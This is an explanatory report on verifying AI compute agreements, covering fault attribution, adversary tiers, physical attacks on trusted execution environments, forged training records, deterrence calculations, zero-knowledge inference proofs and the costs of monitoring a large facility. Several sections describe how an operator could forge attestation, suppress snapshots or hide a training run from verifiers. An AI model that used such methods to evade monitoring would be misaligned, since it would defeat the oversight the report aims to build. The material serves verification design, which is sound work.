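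When a verifier replays a corrupted segment on a healthy machine, the results won't match, even with software that removes the rounding differences between chips. Google used exact replay to find its faulty hardware. If the illustrative facility saves a checkpoint every hour and 40 of the year's 8,760 segments contain an unnoticed fault, a verifier who replays 61 random segments has about a 25 percent chance of finding at least one innocent mismatch.

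Other faults change only how fast a cluster runs. Kimpson and colleagues cite reports that overheating GPUs and congested network links can cut a cluster's throughput by tens of percent for seconds to hours, and that daily temperature changes shift it by 1 or 2 percent. These variations make it harder for a verifier to estimate how long the declared work should have taken.

Machines that are working normally can set off alarms too. The power meter in the same study detects the regular rhythm, about one cycle a second, that training produces as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Large batches of inference can produce a similar rhythm, and so can a GPU's power controller. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each facility's known rhythms, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves. But an operator who knew the list could adjust a training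 run to match a rhythm on it. The study's false-alarm rates also come from a model of inference that nobody has checked against measured power traces.

### Telling a fault from a violation

A mismatch could result from a covert run, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a bug in the verifier's own software, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and describes two ways it can damage an agreement. Checks lose much of their deterrent effect if the operator can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, and the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating.

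Further tests can settle some cases. A third machine can repeat a disputed segment. If its result matches the verifier's replay, the error is in the operator's record. Engineers can then test the chip that produced the record, since a defective chip will often make more errors. These tests don't establish intent, and a chip that passes may still have an intermittent fault.

Missing evidence is worse, because nobody can replay it. At the illustrative facility, about three of the 61 samples would fall on the hidden run, so an operator could explain away the entire run by blaming three lost records on disk failures. The parties could require copies in separate places and agree in advance how many losses they will tolerate, but the limit has to be low enough that an operator can't hide a violation by claiming losses.

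Cankaya proposes testing the system before deployment to identify its typical false positives and their causes. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves the design of that procedure open and asks readers what AI could borrow from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

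### Setting the goal in advance

Nuclear inspectors decide what they need to detect before they begin. The standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount at which one can't rule out a bomb. It gives the standard time limit for detection as one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Planners also choose a detection probability, and they usually set the false-alarm probability of their statistical tests at 5 percent or less to limit how many discrepancies they have to investigate.

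These figures determine how much an inspector has to check. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. Someone who wants 8 kilograms has to empty four of them. An inspector who wants a 90 percent chance of opening at least one empty container has to open 44. The inspector could not calculate this number without the 8-kilogram figure.

A similar goal for the illustrative facility could be to detect a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP with 95 percent probability, while raising a false alarm in no more than 5 percent of years. The rule with 132 samples meets both conditions, as long as its assumptions hold. The time limit is harder to choose, because a developer can copy and use a model as soon as training ends, whereas stolen plutonium must still be made into a weapon. If the operator packs the run into 18 days of one month, four perfect samples that month would detect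 it with 95 percent probability. If the operator spreads the run over the year, detecting it within a month would take 61 samples a month, although only a twelfth of the run would be complete by then.

How much error to accept is a political choice. War on the Rocks describes the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

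## Does the mechanism hold against a party that owns the machines?

A measured error rate is valid only if the instruments work as designed. An operator who owns the machines can open them, replace parts and experiment on spare ones in private, so the rate may not hold if the operator deliberately interferes. Whether a mechanism is secure depends on who the adversary is, what it can access and what it wants. An H100's attestation feature, for example, may protect a cloud customer's model from other software on the machine but fail against an owner who opens the machine.

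### Three tiers of adversary

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a property that a chip either has or lacks, and sorts adversaries into three tiers.

| Adversary | What it can do to hardware it holds | What the defence has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Mostly software attacks, such as altering weakly protected firmware, disguising workloads or exploiting flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
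| Well-resourced groups outside government, in permissive jurisdictions | Physical attacks on selected chips, using equipment on general sale, to extract secrets or corrupt a check | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| States with specialised semiconductor laboratories | Opening chips, altering their circuits and reverse-engineering them, or planting flaws during design and production | Ensure that an attack leaves evidence |

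The H100 has secure boot and signed firmware, which can deal with much of the first tier. But Ansari quotes a RAND report warning that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

The second tier is a problem for on-chip metering. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per security block is a tight budget once designers add protection against physical attacks, because makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that such protection takes up a lot of space. The estimate that the blocks would occupy less than 1 percent of the chip may therefore be too low for a secure version.

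A real operator may be more capable than its tier suggests. The illustrative facility belongs to a company, but one with 16,384 accelerators can afford second-tier attacks, and its government might lend it a laboratory. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies. A regulator checking a domestic company could reasonably assume a weaker adversary.

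### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

A threat model specifies the attackers and attacks that a product should withstand. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) reports that Intel and AMD both exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models, so customers have to trust the place where their confidential virtual machines run. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's counterpart to Intel's TDX, explains that the customer trusts the machine's host not to attack it physically. A developer that runs its own data centre is both the host and the prover.

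In 2025 and 2026, several research groups demonstrated attacks that someone with physical access can carry out. Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and elsewhere disclosed in September 2025, affected Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory. A month later, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed TEE.fail, which works on newer servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. SecurityWeek reports that AMD's SEV-SNP is also affected, and quotes the researchers as saying that they also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, because it relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU as its trust anchor. A verifier therefore can't trust the GPU's report just because the weakness is in the CPU.

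The most recent attack, DDRop, dates from September 2026. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google gained full control of virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX and could forge their attestation. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. The attacker needs equipment costing less than $200, software control of the server and brief physical access to it. The operator of a data centre already has that access, which an outsider would struggle to get.

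Intel and AMD didn't dispute these findings. Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations, as does its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for another physical attack. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

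A vendor's threat model affects which flaws it fixes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that a malicious hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) could exploit, and AMD released mitigations for it. AMD sometimes also fixes flaws outside its threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a flaw in its security processor that requires physical access to exploit, and AMD issued fixes while maintaining that the flaw was out of scope. A verifier would benefit from such fixes but can't count on getting them.

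The vendors leave physical access out of their threat model, which is defensible for their usual customers. A company renting servers from a large cloud provider can often rely on that provider's guards. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the attacks confirm this decision, since they require possession of the running machine. Confidential computing aims to keep the host's software and administrators out of a customer's work, but it relies on the host not to attack the hardware physically, and a verifier can't rely on a prover for that.

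Fixing the weakness will probably require new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory, which is handled by an engine built into the CPU. The DDRop researchers also see no simple software patch. As a mitigation, *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse machines, since those in tightly guarded places are harder to attack. At the illustrative facility, the operator guards the machines, so an endorsement would be useful only if the guards answered to the verifier or to both sides.

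### What a signature is still worth

An attestation report is evidence only while the signing key stays inside the chip. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorised or an attacker has already extracted it. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because whoever holds the key can sign the nonce too.

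Stolen keys also threaten old records. An operator who extracts a key in June could sign a false log dated January. Collecting a commitment when the chip produces each log prevents this, but only for logs made before the theft.

Ansari argues that physical attacks don't scale, because even a state would find it uneconomic to probe or edit thousands of chips one by one. That argument applies better to attacks on the chips themselves than to the recent attacks on server memory. The 793 accelerators that could complete the hidden run in a year would need 100 eight-GPU servers. If one $200 device per server were enough, the equipment would cost $20,000. The operator would worry much more about the labour and the risk of being noticed.

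The research shows that a verifier who can't vouch for the physical security of the machines should treat a valid report as weak evidence if their owner might have forged it. It doesn't show that an operator could keep forging reports from 100 servers for a year while inspectors visit.

### Forged training records

Training logs have a similar problem. In proof of learning, a verifier replays selected segments of training between saved checkpoints. The scheme relied on the expectation that a convincing forgery would take at least as much computation as honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* reported forgeries that passed under different settings of the verifier's test and took a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed. It concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how optimisation works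 in deep learning.

A successful replay therefore shows that a record is internally consistent, within the verifier's tolerance, but not that the recorded training took place.

Each proposed repair removes some of the forger's freedom. Choi and colleagues' protocol stops the forger from choosing the starting weights and data order. Exact replay removes the tolerance in which a forger could hide small errors, and timely commitments stop a developer from inventing the training history after the run.

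None of these repairs has been proven to defeat every forgery. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial replay. Exact arithmetic wouldn't solve this, because a developer can run such code honestly and get a record that replays perfectly.

Shavit's random snapshots offer a stronger defence, but the verifier trusts them only because attestation shows that the approved firmware made them. An operator that can forge the attestation can also suppress the roughly 29,000 snapshots that the hidden run would leave, so the verifier would lose both kinds of evidence.

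### Deterring a cheater who must stay hidden

A mechanism that an adversary can sometimes defeat may still deter it. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell set out the reasoning in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, and Cankaya applies it to AI agreements. If p is the detection probability, L the penalty and G the gain from cheating, a covert adversary is better off complying when

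p × L > G.

Suppose the hidden run would be worth $200 million to the operator of the illustrative facility, and the penalty for a proven violation is $1 billion. The expected penalty then exceeds the value of the run at any detection probability above 20 percent. Five perfect random samples a year would detect the run with 22 percent probability, for an expected penalty of about $220 million. A 95 percent chance of detection would require 61 samples.

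This assumes the operator keeps the $200 million even if caught. If the penalty also included deleting the model, so that a caught operator gained nothing, a detection probability of about 17 percent would be enough.

Repeated cheating raises the operator's risk of getting caught. An operator who attempted a hidden run every year for five years would have a 71 percent chance of getting caught at least once, even with only five samples a year. Unlike an open attacker, who can fail and try again, a covert one has to succeed every time. Cankaya concludes that defending against covert adversaries is far cheaper, and that verifiers can combine several imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

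Some of those checks don't depend on the hardware. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence gathering as separate layers of verification. An operator that tampered with 100 servers would need people to do the work, and any of them might talk. How well this works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

### When deterrence fails

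The gain from a hidden run can be larger than any available penalty. If the run were worth $1.5 billion, a $1 billion penalty wouldn't deter the operator even if detection were certain. For a state that expects a decisive military advantage, the gain may be hard to express in money, and the advantage could leave other states unable to impose the penalty. Detection then has to come early enough to stop the run.

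Plausible excuses have a similar effect. Suppose the verifier detects the hidden run with 95 percent probability, but the operator can pass off four out of five alarms as faults. Only 19 percent of hidden runs would then lead to a penalty, and the expected penalty would fall from $950 million to $190 million, less than the original $200 million gain. More sampling could raise the expected penalty to $200 million at most, so the verifier would do better to improve its investigations.

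The formula also depends on what the operator believes. Cankaya warns that an attacker can practise in secret on a copy of the verification system and use only the attacks that work reliably. The verifier might estimate a 95 percent chance of detection while the operator has good reason to think it is close to zero. An operator who overestimates the system, however, may never test it, which could help the verifier.

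Finally, the model doesn't apply to a party that no longer cares about secrecy. A state that has decided to leave an agreement can expel the inspectors and start training. The other parties will know about it, but the detection system can't stop the training run.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

A tamper-proof device prevents interference, or destroys its secrets before an intruder can reach them. The FlexHEG enclosure is designed to do this by wiping its keys if its sensors detect an intrusion, and it can also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think reaching a high standard of security could take several years.

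A tamper-evident device only has to show that someone has interfered with it. Ansari considers this the right standard against states and compares it with IAEA safeguards, under which a country can break a seal on its own nuclear material but can't easily hide having done so. The standard fits the covert-adversary model well, because a cheater who has to stay hidden must avoid leaving evidence of tampering.

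KU Leuven (2025) stated that someone with physical access to a server's motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving any trace. Even a close inspection of an ordinary server therefore wouldn't reveal that person's tampering. Evidence of it would have to come from something around the server, such as a sealed enclosure or a camera.

If the operator of the illustrative facility tampered with 100 of its 2,048 servers and the tampering always left recognisable marks, inspecting about 60 random servers would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If inspectors recognised the marks only half the time, they would need to inspect about 120 for the same chance. If the tampering left no marks, inspecting all 2,048 would not reveal it.

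Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that they can detect a highly capable adversary tampering with unguarded hardware, so the proposal requires physical monitoring. The parties would continuously watch the building's perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and the cabling of the verifier's equipment. Inspectors would occasionally check random samples of seals, sensors and other parts. Baker and colleagues also want tamper-proof enclosures for servers, but say these still need to be designed and manufactured.

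Guards and cameras can protect cheap, existing hardware without waiting for a new generation of chips. But they have to work all the time, because an attack that takes a few minutes needs only one unobserved visit.

### Trust in the supply chain

Physical security at the data centre can't protect against a flaw that was already in the chip when it arrived. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states. Laboratory attacks have to be repeated on each chip, but a back door added during design, manufacture or packaging could affect a whole production run. The thousands of chips the verifier sees would then be identical and properly signed, but all would have the same weakness.

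Governments may also distrust the manufacturer. In Cankaya's view, rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. An American company's signature on its firmware might satisfy an American regulator but mean little to a Chinese inspector, and the same problem arises with the roles reversed.

One approach is to scan a chip's physical layout and check it against the published design. Baker and colleagues call for a way to do this, and for open, heavily vetted designs for the security features, but both are still research goals. According to Cankaya, nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced chip is free of supply-chain attacks.

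Cankaya's own design tries to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. Each network tap would consist of several very simple devices from different supply chains. Each device would compute the same hashes, and the parties would compare them. To hide something, a prover would have to make every device, including the verifier's own, produce the same false hash, because a missing or mismatched hash would raise an alarm.

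Comparing devices can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. A faulty chip and a compromised one look the same at first, so the parties must still distinguish faults from violations. Simple devices are easier to investigate because there is less in them to check. But programs that interpret the evidence need larger, more complex computers, which can be attacked in more ways.

### Leaks to the verifier

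The prover also has reason to fear the equipment. A foreign verifier might use inspections to steal model weights, training code or customers' data, and a domestic regulator might accidentally leak them. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power. Many developers would refuse a system that put their models at risk, even if it were good at catching cheating.

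Cankaya says secrets could leak through the cable that carries the verifier's hashes, through physical signals such as radio or sound, or through inspectors and guards. Under the proposed defences, the prover would receive a copy of everything the tap sends out and recompute the hashes, so hidden data in the stream would show up as a mismatch. Sensors inside the building could transmit only an alarm, and inspection teams would include people of different backgrounds who watch one another.

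Limiting outgoing data protects a model's weights better than its training code and settings. A covert channel of 1,000 bits a second would carry about 4 gigabytes in a year, which is 0.2 percent of the weights of a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each. The training code and settings could fit in 4 gigabytes many times over, and a rival might value them almost as much as the weights.

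Protecting the prover's information makes the verifier's job harder. A sensor that sends only an alarm can't supply the raw readings an investigator might want, and a verifier who sees only hashes needs a trusted place to examine the data behind them. Cankaya proposes an isolated environment that releases only an answer in an agreed format. The verifier has to trust the answer, and the prover has to trust that nothing else gets out. Cankaya describes the threat model as under-developed and asks security experts to criticise it.

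### What a usable security finding states

"Resistant to tampering" tells a verifier very little. A usable finding specifies the attacker's access, budget and time, and who did the testing.

The reporting on DDRop gives the access required (software control and a brief physical visit), the cost of the equipment and the names of the institutions involved, which include neither Intel nor AMD. It gives no figure for the months of expert work behind the attack. The missing figure matters less to a verifier now that the researchers have published their design and code, because the next attacker won't have to repeat all of that work.

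The testers' independence matters because developers tend to test what they designed for. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, recently released a standard that keeps a model's weights locked until the hardware passes attestation. Help Net Security reports that the standard's public test suite runs 91 checks, all on synthetic certificates, and skips the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Passing these checks shows that the protocol's logic works as written. OPAQUE acknowledges the physical attacks and doesn't claim to prevent them.

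A finding should also state its date and the firmware version it covers. AMD released its first fixes for the security-processor flaw in November 2025 but didn't publish the bulletin until August 2026. In the nine months between, a verifier relying on public bulletins could have accepted unpatched machines without knowing about the flaw.

A good finding from a red-team test, in which a hired team tries to beat the system, might read: "Eight independent specialists with $3 million had sole possession of 20 servers for six months and forged attestation reports on three. Inspectors who didn't know which three found marks of tampering on all three." A verifier could use this result and also see its limits. With only three cases, it is still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with inspectors recognising just 37 percent of such tampering.

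## What would it cost in money, computing time and staff?

The main costs of a verification system are equipment, slower computing, storage, replay and people. Papers often report only one of these, as a percentage, and the percentages are of different quantities. Monitoring equipment that costs 5 percent of the price of the accelerators is bought once, while a 5 percent slowdown lasts as long as the machines run.

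To compare these costs at the illustrative facility, assume round prices of $30,000 for each accelerator, including its share of the server and network, and $2 for an hour of its time. The 16,384 accelerators then cost about $490 million, and a year of their time is worth about $287 million.

Verification slows the operator's own work, and the operator also stores the evidence, which contains its secrets. The verifier pays for its own inspectors and analysts. Replay needs machines that both sides trust, so the two sides have to agree on who buys them. A domestic regulator could charge developers fees to recover its costs, but rival states would probably each pay for the people and equipment they rely on.

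Some evidence costs almost nothing. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record chip-hours, hardware configuration, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, and they don't include machines that a developer owns.

### Slower computing

Confidential computing encrypts data as it moves between processors, so the slowdown depends on how much data moves. During inference on a single GPU, the weights stay in its memory and only prompts and answers cross the encrypted channel. A 4,000-token prompt is a few tens of kilobytes at most, so the channel's speed hardly matters, although each transfer still adds a small delay.

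Training on several GPUs moves far more data than training on one. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent on a single eight-GPU server. If the whole illustrative facility slowed by that much, the lost time would be worth $29 million to $37 million a year.

Training across servers could be slower still. Suppose each accelerator has to exchange 20 gigabytes with other servers in every training step, and the arithmetic in a step takes six seconds. At the 10 gigabytes a second that Asad and Grunseid measured for the encrypted channel, the exchange takes two seconds. Software that exchanges data while the chips are calculating could hide the whole delay. Without any overlap, each step would take a third longer.

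Exact replay also slows training, because the GPUs have to add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. Most of it comes from attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another. Computing the weight updates for attention takes 23 to 82 percent longer, with larger slowdowns for longer texts.

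They estimate from these figures that the overhead for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, would be about 2 to 10 percent of the training budget. That total includes the fixed order of addition and the hashing of intermediate results during training. They give an overhead of 1.6 to 3.3 percent for a simple version of the hashing and expect 0.5 to 1.5 percent for an optimised one.

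The 2 to 10 percent total assumes that each chip stores a share of the weights and collects the rest as needed. Large runs often also split individual matrix multiplications among the chips in a server, which must then exchange their results. Making that exchange repeatable with existing software reduces its bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose software that would avoid this loss, but until someone builds it, the total is probably too low for many frontier runs.

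### Storing the evidence

A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Saving it every hour for 100 days produces 2,400 snapshots, or 4.8 petabytes.

A replay also needs the state of the optimiser, the program that calculates how far to move each weight. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages per weight, and developers usually also store a more precise copy of each weight. Together these typically add 12 bytes per weight, raising the total to 33.6 petabytes. At an assumed $100 a terabyte, storing the weights alone would cost $480,000, and storing the full state would cost about $3.4 million.

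The hashes take up almost no space. At 32 bytes each, 2,400 of them fit in 77 kilobytes. Even if every accelerator hashed its own piece of the model each hour, the hashes would total only 1.3 gigabytes. The verifier can keep its part of the record on a memory stick, while the operator has to keep petabytes of data for as long as the verifier may ask for them.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reduce the storage by keeping only the weights from the last 100 steps, which take 81 terabytes for the 405-billion-parameter model. To answer a question about an older step, the developer restarts from a permanent checkpoint and regenerates the missing weights, which takes extra computing time.

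The operator has the same choice with network traffic. It can store the traffic, or make it exactly reproducible and regenerate whatever the verifier asks for. Traffic averaging just 1 gigabyte a second on the links between the facility's servers and the outside would fill about 32 petabytes a year. If each accelerator sent 10 gigabytes a second to the others, recording that traffic would take 14,000 petabytes a day. Cankaya therefore taps mainly the links to the outside.

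### Replaying part of a run

The cost of replay is proportional to the share of the run that the verifier checks. If the 100-day run used all 16,384 accelerators, it took 39.3 million accelerator-hours, worth $79 million. Replaying all of it would cost the same if the replay were as efficient as the original.

| Share replayed | Hourly segments | Accelerator-hours | Value | Time on 256 accelerators | Time on 1,024 accelerators |
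|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 39,000 | $79,000 | 6 days | 1.6 days |
| 1% | 24 | 393,000 | $790,000 | 64 days | 16 days |
| 10% | 240 | 3.9 million | $7.9 million | 640 days | 160 days |

The verifier can't save money by using a very small cluster. The weights and optimiser state take up 14 terabytes, so it needs at least 175 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold them, unless it moves data in and out of slower storage.

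If 5 percent of the segments are false, replaying two random segments has a 10 percent chance of finding one. Replaying 24 raises the chance to 71 percent, and replaying 240 would almost certainly find one. For a 95 percent chance, the verifier needs to replay 59 segments, or 2.5 percent of the run, which would cost $1.9 million.

In Cankaya's design, each side replays the work on its own equipment and the two compare results, which doubles the cost of replaying. Even with that doubling, replaying 1 percent of the run would cost about $1.6 million, while making the whole run repeatable would cost $1.3 million to $6.4 million at the slowdown measured on eight H100s. That slowdown affects every step, including the great majority that nobody will check.

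The interval between checkpoints also affects the total cost. With a checkpoint every six minutes, replaying 59 segments would cost $190,000, but storing the full state would cost $34 million. With daily checkpoints, storage would cost $140,000, but the verifier would have to replay 45 of the 100 segments for the same chance of detection, at a cost of $35 million. Hourly checkpoints would cost about $5.3 million in all, far less than either.

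### FlashProve and the price of a proof

Cankaya would replace replay with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical. Anthropic's FlashProve, an open-source research prototype released on 2 November 2026, is a working zero-knowledge proof system for inference. It proves that a particular model produced a particular reply while keeping the weights secret. It doesn't cover training, which also requires calculating weight updates.

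Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a single H100 generated proofs for about 110 tokens a second. Preparing the model took 39 minutes, and that preparation covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in around 20 seconds.

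Generating the proof takes the most computing time. Anthropic found that it took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used inference program, needed for the same tokens, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* rounds the range to 70 to 95 and specifies that the comparison is with processing prompts. The multiple would probably be smaller compared with writing replies, because a chip processes a prompt's tokens together, which takes less time per token than writing a reply one token at a time.

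FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

If the operator of the illustrative facility had to prove every request, and each proof took 72 times as much computing as the request itself, about 224 accelerators could process requests while the other 16,160 generated proofs. Proving a random 0.1 percent of requests would be more realistic, since it would add only 7 to 9.5 percent to the computing required. Proving 1 percent would nearly double it.

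The operator would also have to change what it serves. FlashProve handles up to 1,024 tokens at a time and proves a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version matched the whole-number model's preferred tokens at every position. An honest operator that kept serving the ordinary version could therefore fail an exact check.

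Two other recent designs make different compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes 41 to 50 times as much computing time to prove longer requests as its own inference program takes to run them. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and is about 135 megabytes. Enough of these proofs would reveal the model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lets the provider keep its normal software and proves only random samples of the computation. Under the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the work in every reply and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would make the proof 6.6 times as expensive.

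Song also points out that the proof doesn't establish which GPU did the work. A verifier trying to account for a facility's accelerator-hours would still need separate evidence of where and when the computation ran.

The same multiple would be prohibitive for training. Proving all of a declared 18-day run at 70 to 95 times the original computing time would occupy the illustrative facility for another 3.4 to 4.6 years, assuming weight updates are no harder to prove than replies.

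Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to avoid this by proving only random samples of a training step. The developer repeats the step on its GPUs and supplies the results, and the proof checks randomly chosen entries against the hashes made during training. If 1 percent of all entries were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss the error about once in 10^20 attempts. The researchers estimate that these proofs would cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget. They consider proving the backward pass, which calculates the weight updates, their riskiest unsolved problem. FlashProve's much larger figure comes from a working program, whereas theirs will remain an estimate for a design until someone solves that problem.

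### Targets, estimates and measurements

Cankaya wants the equipment added to a data centre to cost less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1 percent. The target is based on what governments and companies might accept. Cankaya adds that paying far more would be sensible if it prevented a catastrophe.

| Figure | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10–13% slowdown from confidential computing (Asad and Grunseid) | Training on eight B200s | Measurement |
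| 1.6–8.2% slowdown for repeatable training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Training on eight H100s | Measurement |
| 2–10% for repeatable training with hashing (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Budget of a run with 405 billion parameters | Estimate |
| 70–95 times for FlashProve (Ticong) | GPU time for processing prompts | Measurement |
| Below 10%, ideally below 1% (Cankaya) | Price of the monitored hardware | Target |
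| Under $1 million over several years (Brass and Aarne) | Servers for checking chip locations | Estimate |

At the illustrative facility, Cankaya's target allows $49 million for the added equipment, or ideally $4.9 million. Replay alone makes the lower figure hard to meet. A cluster with 1 percent as many accelerators as the facility can replay at most 1 percent of its work and costs about 1 percent as much. If each side needs its own cluster, a 1 percent budget lets them replay less than half a percent of the work and leaves nothing for network taps, seals or cameras.

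Two clusters of 1,024 accelerators would cost $61 million, or 12.5 percent of the monitored hardware, and exceed even the upper limit. Two clusters of 256 would cost $15 million, or about 3 percent. The facility can't easily share them with others, because Cankaya keeps both the operator's data and the replay equipment on site.

A 10 percent slowdown would cost the facility $29 million of computing time a year, so within two years the loss would exceed the $49 million equipment budget.

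### The people

Cankaya wants software to do as much of the screening as possible, to protect secrets and to keep up with the volume of checks. People would still have to guard the building, inspect hardware, operate the replay cluster and investigate alarms. A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year, so keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people.

The following estimate for the illustrative facility uses the fault and inspection figures from earlier sections. The time per task and the number of guard posts are assumptions.

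| Task | Assumed workload | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | Four posts, with one guard from each side at all times | 70,000 | 41 |
| Hardware inspectors | 60 random servers a month, two people for a day each | 11,500 | 7 |
| Replay operators | One on duty at all times | 8,800 | 5 |
| Log analysts | 2,800 interruptions, one hour each | 2,800 | 2 |
| Alarm investigators | 100 false alarms a day, two hours each | 73,000 | 43 |
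| Chip specialists | Four suspect machines, five people for six weeks each | 4,800 | 3 |

The 101 people would cost about $20 million a year, at $200,000 each including overheads. That is about four times the lower target for the equipment.

The number of investigators is the least certain figure. It is based on software screening 100,000 workloads a day at this facility with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which would produce about 100 false alarms a day. If a second automatic test correctly cleared 95 of them, two investigators could handle the rest, and the total would fall to 60 people and $12 million a year. Improving the software could therefore save far more than the software would cost to run.

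Guards would then account for two-thirds of the staff. IAEA nuclear inspectors visit most sites only periodically and rely on seals and cameras between visits. AI verifiers could save a lot of money by doing the same, but only if cameras covered every approach to the machines and someone responded quickly when a camera failed.

Money can't solve every staffing problem. The chip specialists need laboratory skills, security clearance and the trust of both governments, and few people are likely to meet all these requirements. One facility needs the equivalent of only three full-time chip specialists, but 50 similar facilities would need 150, out of about 3,000 staff in total.

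A shortage of investigators also weakens detection. If the facility had 100 alarms a day and enough staff to resolve only 80 of them, a backlog of 1,800 would build up in three months. Investigators working through the alarms in order would then take more than three weeks to reach a new one, so the operator could finish the 18-day hidden run before anyone looked at the alarm it caused.

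## Why can every component work and the whole system still fail?

A verification system can fail even when every component works, because failures can arise where components connect or in gaps that no component covers. For example, a power meter may correctly flag a hidden training run, but the alarm may sit in a queue until the run is over. Testing each component separately won't reveal such failures.

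### Links in series

To get from an operator's claim to a verdict, a verifier must cover the hardware, capture evidence, keep it intact, interpret it and settle anomalies. Engineers call this a series system, meaning that the verifier detects a hidden run only if all five steps work. If each step works 95 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all five work together 0.95^5, or 77 percent, of the time. The system therefore misses almost one hidden run in four, even though each step fails only one time in 20. To reach 95 percent overall, each step would have to work 99 percent of the time.

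When the links' failures are related, the chance that the whole system works can range from 75 percent, if no two links ever fail at the same time, to 95 percent, if they always fail together.

These figures treat failures as accidents, but a cheating operator looks for the weakest point. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. The verifier has to confirm that the operator described its declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that the declared machines did no other large-scale work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A violator only has to evade one of these checks. If their detection probabilities are 95, 90, 85 and 40 percent, a well-informed violator will choose the last and face a 40 percent chance of being caught. Raising the first probability to 99 percent would not change that. The violator may do even better by spreading small violations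 over several subgoals.

### Layers in parallel

Independent layers of evidence have the opposite effect, because only one has to detect a hidden run. If two layers each detect it with 60 percent probability, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they detect it 84 percent of the time. A third such layer would raise this to about 94 percent.

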